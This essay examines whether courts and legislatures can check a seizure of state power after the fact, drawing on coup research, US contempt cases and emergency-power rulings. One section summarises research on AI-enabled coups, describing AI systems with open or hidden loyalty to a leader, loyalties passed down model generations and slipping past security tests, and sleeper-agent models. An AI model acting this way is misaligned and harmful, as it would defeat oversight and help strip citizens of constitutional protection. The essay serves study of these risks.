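# Can Courts and Legislatures Check an AI-Enabled Seizure of State Power After the Fact?

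## Seizures of power, review after the fact, and the role of AI

A seizure of power is the taking of control over a state by means that its constitution forbids, such as when soldiers arrest a president or a president closes parliament. Under most constitutions, a court may afterward declare the act void, a legislature may remove the person responsible, and a criminal court may send that person to prison. Judges and legislators command no troops, so they rely on other people to enforce these decisions. In 2025, researchers on AI governance argued that very capable AI could let one person or a small group take over a state with hardly any human helpers. If they are right, AI would worsen the old constitutional problem of how to hold someone to the law when they already control the army, the police and the other means of force.

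### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military, or by other elites inside the state, to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters who deposed President Gorbachev in 1991 did so for three days, so their attempt failed by this test.

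Powell and Thyne's definition does not require bloodshed, but each of its parts excludes some cases. A Thai general who advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 applied political pressure but broke no law. The Tanzanian army that drove out Idi Amin in 1979 was a foreign force. South Vietnamese officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians in December 1964, but they left the president in place.

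*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines a self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*) as a chief executive's effort to keep or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down. It argues that the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was a failed self-coup. The standard example of a successful self-coup is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and soldiers then patrolled Lima (TheCollector, *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*).

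Estimates of the number of self-coups vary widely. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found 31 in a dataset of 943 coups of all kinds since 1949, while Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 between 1950 and 2022. He attributes discrepancies among the existing datasets partly to disagreement over what a self-coup is.

Entrenchment means making one's hold on power hard to remove, for example by abolishing term limits or filling the courts with allies. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe it as the ways incumbents shield themselves and their policies from normal democratic change. They distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, from functional alternatives that leave those rules unchanged. A review of Paul Starr's book on entrenchment in the journal *Democracy*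 illustrates the formal kind with a party that wins by a simple majority, then changes the rules so that repealing its laws requires a two-thirds majority.

A leader can take over a state gradually, through a long series of statutes, appointments and referendums that each have some legal basis, so it can be hard to say what counts as a self-coup. *Incumbent takeovers*, a dataset article covering 1918 to 2019, lists 495 expansions of power by 279 leaders in 132 countries. Goldsmith treats self-coups as overlapping with such takeovers, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues distinguish the slow legal route from the sudden illegal one. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the 2025 argument about AI, uses a looser term. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he equates an "executive coup" with a self-coup and gives Venezuela as the best example, though he concedes that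 nobody can say exactly when the old order ended there.

A gradual seizure of power is harder for a court to check than a sudden one. Sending troops into parliament is one conspicuous act on a known date, but a president who seizes power over fifteen years does so through a few hundred acts, most of which a judge might uphold if they came up one at a time.

Governments also often break the law without seizing power. For example, a ministry collects a tax that no statute authorises, a taxpayer sues and wins, and the ministry refunds the money or asks parliament for a new statute. The tax is illegal, but nobody threatens the court, and voters can still vote the government out. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count an illegal act as a self-coup only if the chief executive initiates it, uses or threatens coercion, and targets another branch of government.

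A government that loses in court and carries on regardless is hard to classify. Ignoring one ruling about a tax hardly amounts to a self-coup. But Pion-Berlin and colleagues include coercion that blocks a single legislative or judicial action and leaves the institution in place, so a president can qualify without closing the courts. The best working test is probably whether the government has used force or threats against the body reviewing it. Whether a long run of quietly ignored judgments counts would still be debatable.

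### What review after the fact consists of

In review after the fact, a court, legislature or other body judges an act already done, and can annul the act or remove or punish the person who did it. Other checks apply before the act, such as a search warrant or a rule that two officers must approve an order. The main forms of review after the fact differ in who decides and, more importantly here, in who must act for the decision to take effect.

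| Form | Who decides | Legal effect | Who must then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment | A constitutional or other high court | The decree, law or appointment is void | Officials, by ceasing to apply it |
| Injunction | A court | A named person or agency must do something or stop doing it | That person or agency; failing that, court officers or police |
| Impeachment | The legislature, in some countries together with a court | An office-holder loses office | Staff, guards and commanders, by refusing the former office-holder's orders |
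| Repeal | The legislature | A statute or decree ceases to apply | Officials who had been working under it |
| Criminal trial | A criminal court, on a prosecutor's charge | A person receives a sentence | Police who make the arrest, and prison staff |
| Regional judgment | An international court, such as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights | The state has breached a treaty and may owe a remedy | Usually the government of that same state |

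An injunction is a borderline case of review after the fact because it governs future conduct, though in practice a judge usually issues one after somebody has begun, or openly prepared, the conduct complained of. A legislature reviewing a president's conduct can itself break the constitution by abusing impeachment. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call it a legislative coup when a congress removes a president without following the normal procedure, for instance by presenting no evidence or leaving no time for a defence. They admit that the number of violations required is a judgement call.

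At least one serious account of self-coups leaves out the last column of the table. The political scientist Gretchen Helmke models a president deciding whether to attack another branch as weighing the risk of punishment, because courts may rule the move unconstitutional and legislatures may impeach or pass a motion of no confidence. In her account, such retaliation brings down the president. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that an army willing to back the president can cancel any of these measures, and that Helmke's calculation holds only where rulings and votes are still obeyed and enforced.

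Their figures give the objection some support. Of the self-coups that began under dictatorships, 18 of 21 succeeded, compared with 2 of 7 that began under presidential democracies. Seven cases are very few, and the two kinds of regime differ in many ways besides the loyalty of their armies. But Pion-Berlin and colleagues also compared individual attempts and concluded that military backing distinguished the successes from the failures.

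### Four moments at which review may come

A ruling that would matter on the first night of a coup may be worthless a year later, and may matter again after twenty.

While an attempt to seize power is under way, nobody knows who will win. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain this stage. On Singh's account, officers want above all to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' task is to make their victory look settled. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could prevail this way over a majority that privately supports the government, provided the members of that majority do not know each other's views. Such attempts can also fail, as Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's did in Senegal in 1962 because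 he could not win support throughout the military. A judgment issued at this stage reaches many soldiers and officials who have not yet chosen a side.

Soon after a successful attempt, the new rulers hold the capital, but judges appointed under the old government may still be in office, and ministries and foreign governments are working out how to treat the new rulers. Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule roughly separates the attempt from this stage, though they call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. Holding power for a week also doesn't show what the plotters will do with it. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, held elections and banned members of the military from running.

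Once a usurper has consolidated his rule, he has had time to replace judges, rewrite the constitution and promote loyal officers. People may still be able to petition a court, but many military regimes have let congresses and courts go on functioning, so an open court is weak evidence that judges can rule against the government.

After a usurper falls, someone else controls the police and the prisons. Prosecutors can then charge him and judges can strike down his decrees, but he has already held power for years.

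These stages fit a sudden seizure best. A slow takeover often has no night of the coup, and a court may face a ruler who has already consolidated power without ever seeing what looked like an emergency. Venezuela's courts, for example, would have had trouble telling which stage they were in.

### What makes a seizure "AI-enabled"

Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. It names three ways advanced AI could free a would-be ruler from that dependence.

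One way AI could enable a seizure of power is through an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader, meaning that it follows the leader's orders even when they conflict with the law or with anyone else's orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state but leave unclear which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, a president replaces officials throughout the executive branch with AI that performs only minimal legal checks, and the judiciary allows it under pressure from him.

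Hidden loyalty is harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought worries most about hidden loyalty that originates in an AI company. In its scenario, a chief executive who has already replaced his staff with obedient AI tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually a later system passes the army's security tests and goes into service. Forethought cites early evidence from "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

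Inspectors would probably have noticed a hidden loyalty in an AI model in 2025. Forethought grants that such deception was then basic and easy to discover, and that detection methods will improve too. But it worries that an auditor may have weaker AI than the company under audit, or may lack access to the model's training data and internal workings. The danger from hidden loyalties depends heavily on whether detection keeps pace with deception, which is an open technical question.

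The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. Rising costs, or a government decision to centralise development, may reduce the number of leading AI projects, and within each project a few executives or officials may keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. They could use these capabilities to design weapons, break into military computers, or find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that power could accumulate inside an AI company undetected, because companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them and may never release some of them.

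The risk factors also reinforce one another. A company head with openly loyal systems can use them to plant hidden loyalties, and one with exclusive access can plant loyalties that nobody else is equipped to find. Davidson suggests in the interview that a plotter might need only a tenth of the AI systems to obey if the other nine tenths do nothing in response to a constitutional crisis.

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. A head of state would be carrying out a self-coup and a general an ordinary coup, but a company executive fits neither category. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires perpetrators from inside the state, so a chief executive who took over the government with a private army of drones would have seized power without staging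 a coup. He would also be a private citizen, so the police could arrest him until his forces became stronger than theirs.

The danger of people using AI to seize state power differs from the better-known danger of an AI system taking power for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence separately from takeover by AI. Alignment research usually aims to make AI reliably do what its controllers want. Achieving this would not remove the danger of human takeover, because the controllers may be the ones seizing power.

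All of these risks involve AI far more capable than that of 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They report that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI superior to human experts was plausible within five or ten years, but acknowledge broad disagreement. Open and hidden loyalties matter mainly once armies and governments deploy such systems, while exclusive access to them could be dangerous even without such deployment. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the historical evidence behind them comes from coups carried out by people. That evidence shows that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, but it can't establish how likely an AI-enabled coup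 is.

### The question of enforcement

A court's judgment takes effect only when people outside the courtroom act on it, for reasons that range from habit to fear of what their colleagues will do. Forethought points out that this dependence restrains the courts, because the army would be unlikely to go along if a supreme court baselessly claimed all legislative and executive power. But it also weakens a court that rules against the person who commands the army, especially if the army consists largely of machines built to obey him. Even if the law is entirely clear, the judges have ruled against him, and the legislature has voted to remove him, it is unclear who would carry out the judgment when he commands the enforcers.

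## Why lawful governments usually obey courts and legislatures

### From a judge's order to compliance

Governments often lose in court, and in established democracies they usually comply, though it isn't obvious why. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist No. 78* (1788), wrote that the courts would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and would need the executive's help even to make their judgments effective. The United States is a useful case because its presidents have rarely defied the courts openly, and several groups have recently begun to count the times executive officials disobey them.

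Suppose a federal judge rules that an agency has unlawfully cancelled grants and orders it to resume paying them. The court clerk enters the order on the docket, and the Justice Department lawyers who represent the agency receive it. They tell the agency's own lawyers what the order requires, those lawyers advise the officials running the programme, and somebody in a finance office releases the money. Everyone in this chain except the judge and the clerk works for the executive branch.

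If the money doesn't arrive, the plaintiff goes back to the judge. A long negotiation tends to follow, according to *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018). The agency says it lacks staff, money or information, and the judge, who can't easily check, grants an extension or adds deadlines and progress reports. One judge spent six years adjusting his orders before the federal health department gave Medicare recipients clearer notices when it denied them benefits.

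The judge's last resort is contempt, a formal finding that someone has disobeyed a court order. In civil contempt, the judge can jail or repeatedly fine the offender until he complies, or make him compensate the plaintiff. In criminal contempt, the judge imposes a fixed fine or jail term for disobedience that has already happened. A president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt.

The US Marshals, who belong to the Justice Department, would make the arrest. The president appoints and can dismiss their leaders. But a statute requires the marshals to carry out all federal court orders, and the government can't fire ordinary deputies without cause. Parrillo found no sign in any contempt case since the Civil War that a president might call the marshals off.

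Specialists in appropriations law generally think an agency can pay court fines out of the funds Congress gave it for the programme in question. If they are right, a court can collect a fine from an agency even though the Constitution bars anyone from drawing money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it.

Congress depends on the executive in much the same way. It can cut off a programme's funds, but this works only if Treasury officials stop paying. When it holds an official in contempt for ignoring a subpoena, it normally asks a federal prosecutor to bring the charge, and that prosecutor answers to the attorney general.

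### Contempt findings without punishment

Parrillo studied what happens when a federal agency refuses to comply with a court order. Published appeals rulings contain little about this, so he and his research team searched a large database of federal opinions, including those of trial courts, and found more than 650 in which judges seriously considered holding an agency in contempt. They also searched trial-court dockets from about 1990 onward and found over 1,400 suits in which someone had started contempt proceedings against an agency or official, or about one a week. Judges made a contempt finding in only 67 of the opinions and 15 additional suits.

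Punishment was much rarer still. Judges tried to fine an agency thirteen times, and a higher court or similar body blocked the fine in all but three minor cases, sometimes with only hours to spare. In four cases a judge jailed an official or credibly threatened to, and no official spent more than a few hours in custody. Fines on individual officials stood in three cases where the agency had truly disobeyed, and ranged from $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars.

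In the most dramatic case, in 1951, a federal appeals court came within two days of jailing a cabinet member, Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer, who was resisting a judgment in a dispute over a shipping company. The Supreme Court put the sanction on hold, and the plaintiffs eventually settled at a large discount. According to the Cato Institute, Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that the Court had readily let strict contempt penalties stand against ordinary litigants.

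Parrillo nonetheless concludes that the shame of a contempt finding deters officials. Federal officials work among people who regard obeying the courts as part of the job, and the Justice Department lawyers who represent them will appear before the same judges again. Agencies that had ignored an order often moved quickly once a plaintiff filed a contempt motion. He also thinks judges have good reason never to admit that they won't punish, since even a remote chance of jail may worry an official.

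Parrillo's evidence that punishment is rare is stronger than his evidence that shame makes agencies comply. He could count fines and jail terms, but he had to infer the effect of shame from interviews, officials' statements and the course of particular lawsuits. These sources can't establish how many agencies would have complied without shame. He also says shame would lose its force if disobedience stopped looking rare, or if officials stopped caring what the people condemning them thought, for instance because their own party refused to see a contempt finding as a disgrace.

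### Truman's steel mills and Lincoln's prisoner

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike about to begin, President Harry Truman ordered Sawyer, the same Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president had no power to seize the mills without authority from Congress. Truman thought the decision was badly wrong, but he returned the mills the same day. Obeying the Court led to the strike he had tried to prevent, which lasted more than seven weeks.

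Abraham Lincoln's government disobeyed a court order in 1861. Soldiers in Maryland arrested John Merryman on suspicion of helping the rebellion and held him at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify his detention. The general in command declined to produce Merryman, saying Lincoln had authorised him to suspend the writ. Taney then sent a marshal to summon the general for contempt, but the guards would not let the marshal in. Taney conceded that the marshal could not overcome the garrison, wrote an opinion holding the suspension unconstitutional, and had a copy sent to Lincoln. Merryman stayed in the fort for several more weeks.

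Historians and lawyers still argue over how to describe this. Seth Barrett Tillman, a legal scholar whom Parrillo cites, denies that the Lincoln administration defied the court's order in *Ex parte Merryman*, and Taney's opinion, as it reached Lincoln, contained no command addressed to him. But for the question of whether judges can restrain a man with an army, it matters more that a general refused to produce a prisoner and that his soldiers turned away the officer the court sent.

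The two presidents differed in their circumstances as well as in their respect for judges. Lincoln faced a rebellion near the capital while Congress was not in session. Truman was fighting a war abroad, and he had invited Congress to overrule or support him but got no answer. Lincoln needed only a garrison to keep a gate shut, whereas Truman needed many civilians to cooperate, including steel executives, bankers and the companies' managers.

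According to Parrillo, the literature gives no example of a president openly defying a court order since 1865. This record may make presidents look more obedient than they were, because judges can avoid giving orders that a president might ignore. In 1942, when the Supreme Court was considering the military trial of captured Nazi saboteurs, the attorney general told two justices he was worried that President Franklin Roosevelt would execute the men whatever the Court did. The Court let the trial go ahead. Its reasons may have been purely legal, since courts often defer to presidents in emergencies, but the case isn't good evidence that presidents obey courts.

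### Court orders and the US executive in 2025 and 2026

Governments can also disobey courts without openly defying them. The best count of non-compliance in disputes over government policy comes from an Associated Press review of court records by Thanawala (2026), *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. In the first 15 months of Donald Trump's second term, trial judges ruled that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked a government action. Legal scholars and former judges told the AP that they could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent administrations.

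Immigration detention has produced many more violations. The legal publication Lawfare tracks habeas cases in which the government failed to comply with a court order, and had counted more than 350 by April 2026 (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026, *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). Lawfare used an AI model to search court dockets across the country, and a person then checked that a judge had found a violation in each case (Pompilio, *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). The tracker counts cases, some of which contain several violations, and it includes missed filings as well as late releases and forbidden transfers.

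A few courts have made their own lists of violated orders. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, listed at least 96 orders the government had violated in 74 cases since the start of that month, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* reports that a corrected and expanded tally in February reached 210 violations in 143 cases.

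Other published figures are looser because they include cases without a formal finding of non-compliance. Judges had accused the administration of resisting about 34% of the 165 court orders in a *Washington Post* analysis cited by The Independent's *What order?* Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed 16 cases of non-compliance in September 2025 and 26 by late November, but some entries record only a judge's concern.

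The administration's defenders say that it is generally complying, appealing and winning. They have a point about the appeals, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits the AP examined, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's response to the violation, or both. But an order binds the government until a higher court suspends or overturns it, as Schiltz reminded the immigration agency ICE in remarks that Just Security quotes. A later win on appeal shouldn't count as having complied in the meantime. The AP also found that officials eventually backed down in about a third of the lawsuits.

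Contempt has worked in these cases much as Parrillo would have predicted. When ICE failed to release a detainee in Minnesota, Schiltz ordered the agency's acting director to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt. The government released the man within hours, according to Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026), and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. In Colorado, a judge found ICE officers in contempt for freeing people under court orders and arresting them again moments later, according to a ruling obtained by the tabloid site RadarOnline (*Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge as Ruling Exposes Secretive Rearrest Policy*, 2026). She imposed no further sanction because ICE had by then dropped the practice. A Pennsylvania judge held three senior officials in civil contempt, as Boyle (2026) reports in *Pa.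 Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*.

Judges can still get individual detainees released by threatening individual officials, but they have been less able to change how the agencies behave afterward. An immigration lawyer quoted in Balls & Strikes says the government used to tighten its procedures after getting into trouble but no longer seems to. Parrillo thought the shame of contempt depended largely on its rarity, and with hundreds of violations on record, disobedience no longer looks rare.

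Still, in about seven of every eight lawsuits where a court blocked a policy, the AP found no ruling that the government had violated the order. Some violations may have escaped notice, but a government that no longer cared about courts would surely have a worse record. The government's officials still have some reasons to obey. Their authority comes from the same law as the judges' authority, they expect other officials to comply, and they fear losing office or being prosecuted.

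### Officials hold their authority under the same law

A general can give orders to a colonel because statutes and commissions make him the colonel's superior. The Treasury pays the president's guards because Congress voted the money. A president who announces that court judgments don't bind him may therefore lead his subordinates to ask why they have to obey his orders.

The problem with this argument is that people don't usually withdraw their obedience all at once. Lincoln's attorney general, Edward Bates, asserted that a president may disobey court orders that conflict with his own view of the law, and Union officers kept obeying Lincoln. They could believe that he was wrong about Merryman and still regard him as the lawful president. A government can disobey the courts on one subject for a long time without anyone concluding that it has lost its right to rule.

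Officials' dependence on the law seems to affect what they claim more reliably than what they do. Thanawala reports that in the 2025 and 2026 cases, government lawyers mostly argued about the meaning of words, cited favourable appeals rulings or said that the conduct fell outside the order. One judge barred the Department of Homeland Security from tying disaster relief to states' cooperation on immigration. The department kept the condition in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overrode his ruling, which the judge called "ham-handed".

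A government that claims to be complying, even insincerely, has conceded that it ought to comply, so a judge can examine the claim and reject it in public. This gives courts some leverage, but it doesn't guarantee that a president will give way on a matter he cares about.

### Officials act on what they expect others to do

An official who receives an unlawful order may well want to refuse it. But an official who refuses alone usually loses their job, or worse, and someone else carries out the order anyway. Refusing is much safer when most colleagues also refuse, and together they may stop the order. Each official's decision therefore depends on what they expect the others to do.

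The political scientist Barry Weingast gave this idea its best-known form in 1997, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of either group, and he stays in power unless both groups challenge him. If only one does, its challenge fails and leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing.

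A clever ruler in this model targets one group at a time. The group he leaves alone has little immediate reason to risk anything for the other, and he can give it a share of what he has taken. Its reason to help is longer-term, because if it stays silent now, it can't expect support when the ruler targets it later. The groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Weingast calls this a coordination problem, meaning that people would do better by acting together but need a way to settle when and how.

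They can solve it by agreeing in advance on limits that everyone can recognise, for example in a constitution, and by treating a breach against either group as a reason for both to resist. The ruler then keeps within the limits out of self-interest, because he expects to lose power if he crosses them. Economists call this arrangement self-enforcing because it needs no outside body to enforce it.

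Constitutional wording is often vague, however, and people on opposite sides of politics will read it differently when it matters. A court can settle the question by ruling publicly that the ruler has exceeded constitutional limits. The ruling is useful because it is public, so a colonel who hears it knows that the other colonels have heard it too, and that they know he has. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) makes a related argument that human rights laws, if everyone knows of them and knows that others do, can coordinate what administrators expect of one another when the government asks them to violate rights.

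An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a president needs ten army units to close the legislature, and that the seizure fails if at least seven refuse. Each unit decides independently of the others. If *p* is the probability that any one unit refuses, the probability that the seizure fails is

P(at least 7 refuse) = Σ (from k = 7 to 10) C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10 − k)

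where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of ten. With *p* = 0.3 before any ruling, the seizure fails about 1% of the time. If a supreme court then declares it illegal, and this raises *p* to 0.8, it fails about 88% of the time. The judges have commanded nobody, yet the president will now probably lose.

The result depends heavily on how much the ruling sways the soldiers. If it raised *p* only to 0.5, the seizure would fail about 17% of the time. Nobody has measured this effect in any army, and it must vary with the court's reputation and whether the judges were unanimous.

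The assumption that units decide independently is a more serious problem. Weingast argues that people watch one another, and soldiers in a coup certainly do. In the extreme case, where all ten units always do the same thing, the seizure fails exactly as often as a single unit would refuse, which is 30% of the time without the ruling and 80% with it. The ruling still helps a good deal, but the seizure is no longer nearly certain to succeed without it.

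Soldiers who watch one another can also end up obeying an order that each of them privately thinks is illegal. Suppose each of ten commanders will refuse only if he expects at least six others to refuse with him. All ten will obey if they expect the others to obey, and all ten will refuse if they expect the others to refuse. A court ruling can change those expectations, but so can a plotter who convinces the commanders that he has already won. If he gets his message out first, or stops the ruling from reaching the barracks, the ruling may have no effect.

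The example also treats all ten units as equally important. In practice, plotters choose which units to send, and one loyal battalion in the capital can matter more than several disloyal ones in the provinces.

### Fear of losing office or facing prosecution

Richard Nixon is the clearest American example of a leader obeying a court out of fear. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over tape recordings that a prosecutor wanted as evidence against his former aides. He complied, although he knew the tapes would damage him. He resigned about two weeks later, once it was clear that Congress would remove him. Keeping the tapes would have given Congress another ground for impeachment, so its power to remove him helped the Court get its order obeyed.

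Subordinates have their own reasons to be wary of unlawful orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that US law protects federal employees from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, while those who go along may face criminal charges under a later president. An official given an order of doubtful legality therefore has to consider whether a future Justice Department would prosecute.

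These threats are weaker in practice than they appear. Courts rarely succeed in enforcing contempt penalties against federal officials, and the government customarily pays fines that officials incur in their work. A president can pardon his subordinates for federal crimes and has considerable immunity himself. The Senate has never convicted an impeached president. Officials' fear therefore comes mostly from elections, because a government that expects to hand over power one day has to consider what its successors will find in its files. Officials who think their own side will stay in office indefinitely have much less to fear.

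### What a usurper lacks

A usurper has no constitutional claim to office that defying a court could weaken. Truman could accept the Supreme Court's ruling against his seizure of the steel mills and remain president under the same Constitution the Court had applied. A colonel who has just deposed the president has power only because people obey him, so ignoring a judge undermines no legal authority of his own. The leader of a self-coup falls between these cases, since he came to office lawfully and his officers still hold commissions under the old constitution. He has good reason to keep claiming that the law is on his side, at least until his hold on the army no longer depends on it.

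Fear of punishment also gives a usurper a reason to defy the courts. A lawful president who obeys an adverse ruling loses a policy, but a usurper who obeys loses power and may stand trial for seizing it. The harsher the sentence he faces, the more reason he has to fight on. His subordinates can still escape punishment by changing sides early, but they will do so only if they think he will lose.

Only one of the three reasons, the expectation that others will obey the court, restrains a usurper in much the way it restrains a lawful president. He can weaken that expectation by controlling the news, dismissing officers whose loyalty he doubts and making his victory look settled. But as long as he needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, a ruling can still bring him down if it convinces enough of them that their colleagues will refuse.

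## Emergency powers and how courts review them

Most constitutions let the government do things during a war, rebellion or disaster that it may not do otherwise, such as ruling by decree or detaining people without charge. An emergency power is authority of this kind that a constitution or statute grants for a crisis and limits in advance. Judges can enforce those limits, but a leader planning a self-coup can still start by gaining extra authority legally.

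### Who may declare an emergency, and for how long

South Africa's constitution sets unusually extensive limits on emergency powers. The government may declare a state of emergency only under an Act of Parliament, and only when something such as war, insurrection or natural disaster threatens the life of the nation. The declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs the votes of 60% of the members. Any competent court may decide whether the declaration is valid.

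The United States has much looser rules. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency alone. It lapses after a year unless he renews it, and he can renew it indefinitely. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held in an immigration case that such votes have no legal force unless the president gets a chance to veto them. Congress therefore needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019, it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House fell short of overriding him. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force.

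International law also places some limits on emergency powers. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, lets a government depart from certain rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion, and must tell the other member states which provisions it is setting aside and why.

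The treaty bars governments from suspending some rights even in an emergency, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, freedom of thought and religion, and protection from retroactive criminal punishment. The rights to liberty and to vote are not among them. The UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded in 2001 that detainees must still be able to ask a court whether their detention is lawful, but the committee cannot force a government to comply.

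An official who relies on an emergency power points to a legal text and claims that the situation meets its conditions. If it doesn't, he has acted unlawfully. If he instead pleads state necessity, he claims that the danger justified an act for which he had no legal authority. The judge then has no agreed list of conditions or expiry date to apply, and has to work out the limits after the act.

Lincoln used both arguments in July 1861, when he explained to Congress why he had suspended habeas corpus. The Constitution permits suspension during a rebellion if public safety requires it, but does not specify who may order it. Lincoln claimed that the president could, which is an argument about an emergency power. He also asked whether he should let every other law go unenforced to avoid violating this one. He could have made this argument from necessity even if the Constitution had banned suspension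 outright.

### Milligan, Korematsu and the Belmarsh detainees

In October 1864 soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the Civil War, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring with the rebels. The government claimed its war powers allowed officers to try a civilian hundreds of miles from the fighting. The Supreme Court ordered his release in April 1866 and published its reasons that December. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no authority over him, and five held that even Congress could not authorise military trials of civilians where the ordinary courts were open.

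The government released Milligan, who later sued over his treatment and won five dollars. But the war had been over for a year when the Court ruled. Justice David Davis, who wrote for the majority, conceded that the wartime mood had not allowed the calm needed to decide such a question. Despite the ruling, Congress authorised military commissions across the defeated South in 1867.

Judges have often deferred more to governments when ruling during an emergency. In 1942 the US Army ordered people of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast, and the government sent roughly 120,000 of them, mostly American citizens, to camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, stayed, and a court convicted him of violating the order. The government argued that officers did not have time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted this argument and upheld his conviction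 by six votes to three, so the government had no adverse ruling to obey.

The same day, the Court held unanimously in *Ex parte Endo* that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it conceded was loyal. The day before, the army had announced that the exclusion would end.

Korematsu's conviction stood until 1983, when a federal judge threw it out because government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims. The justices had taken their facts from the party whose conduct they were reviewing. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, but he did not think the courts could restrain a war power that had fallen into unscrupulous hands. He thought the main restraint on people who command a country's physical force had to be the political judgment of their contemporaries.

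The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against a government during a declared emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if he could not deport them. The government held several of them in Belmarsh prison in London and claimed that the threat justified setting aside the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, which has an emergency clause much like Article 4.

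On 16 December 2004 the Lords ruled against the government by eight to one. Only Lord Hoffmann denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. Most of the others left that question largely to ministers and Parliament, and considered whether the detentions were proportionate to the threat. Some British citizens posed the same danger, but the government was not detaining them without charge. Detaining only foreigners was therefore discriminatory and hard to justify as strictly necessary.

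Under British law, the Lords could declare the statute incompatible with the Convention but could not strike it down, so the government did not have to release the detainees. The government chose when and how to comply. It kept the detention power for about three more months, until Parliament replaced it with "control orders", which imposed curfews and other restrictions on both citizens and foreigners.

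### Tariffs and the National Guard

The US Supreme Court has recently reviewed two emergency measures much faster. In February 2025 Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. No president had used the statute for tariffs before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

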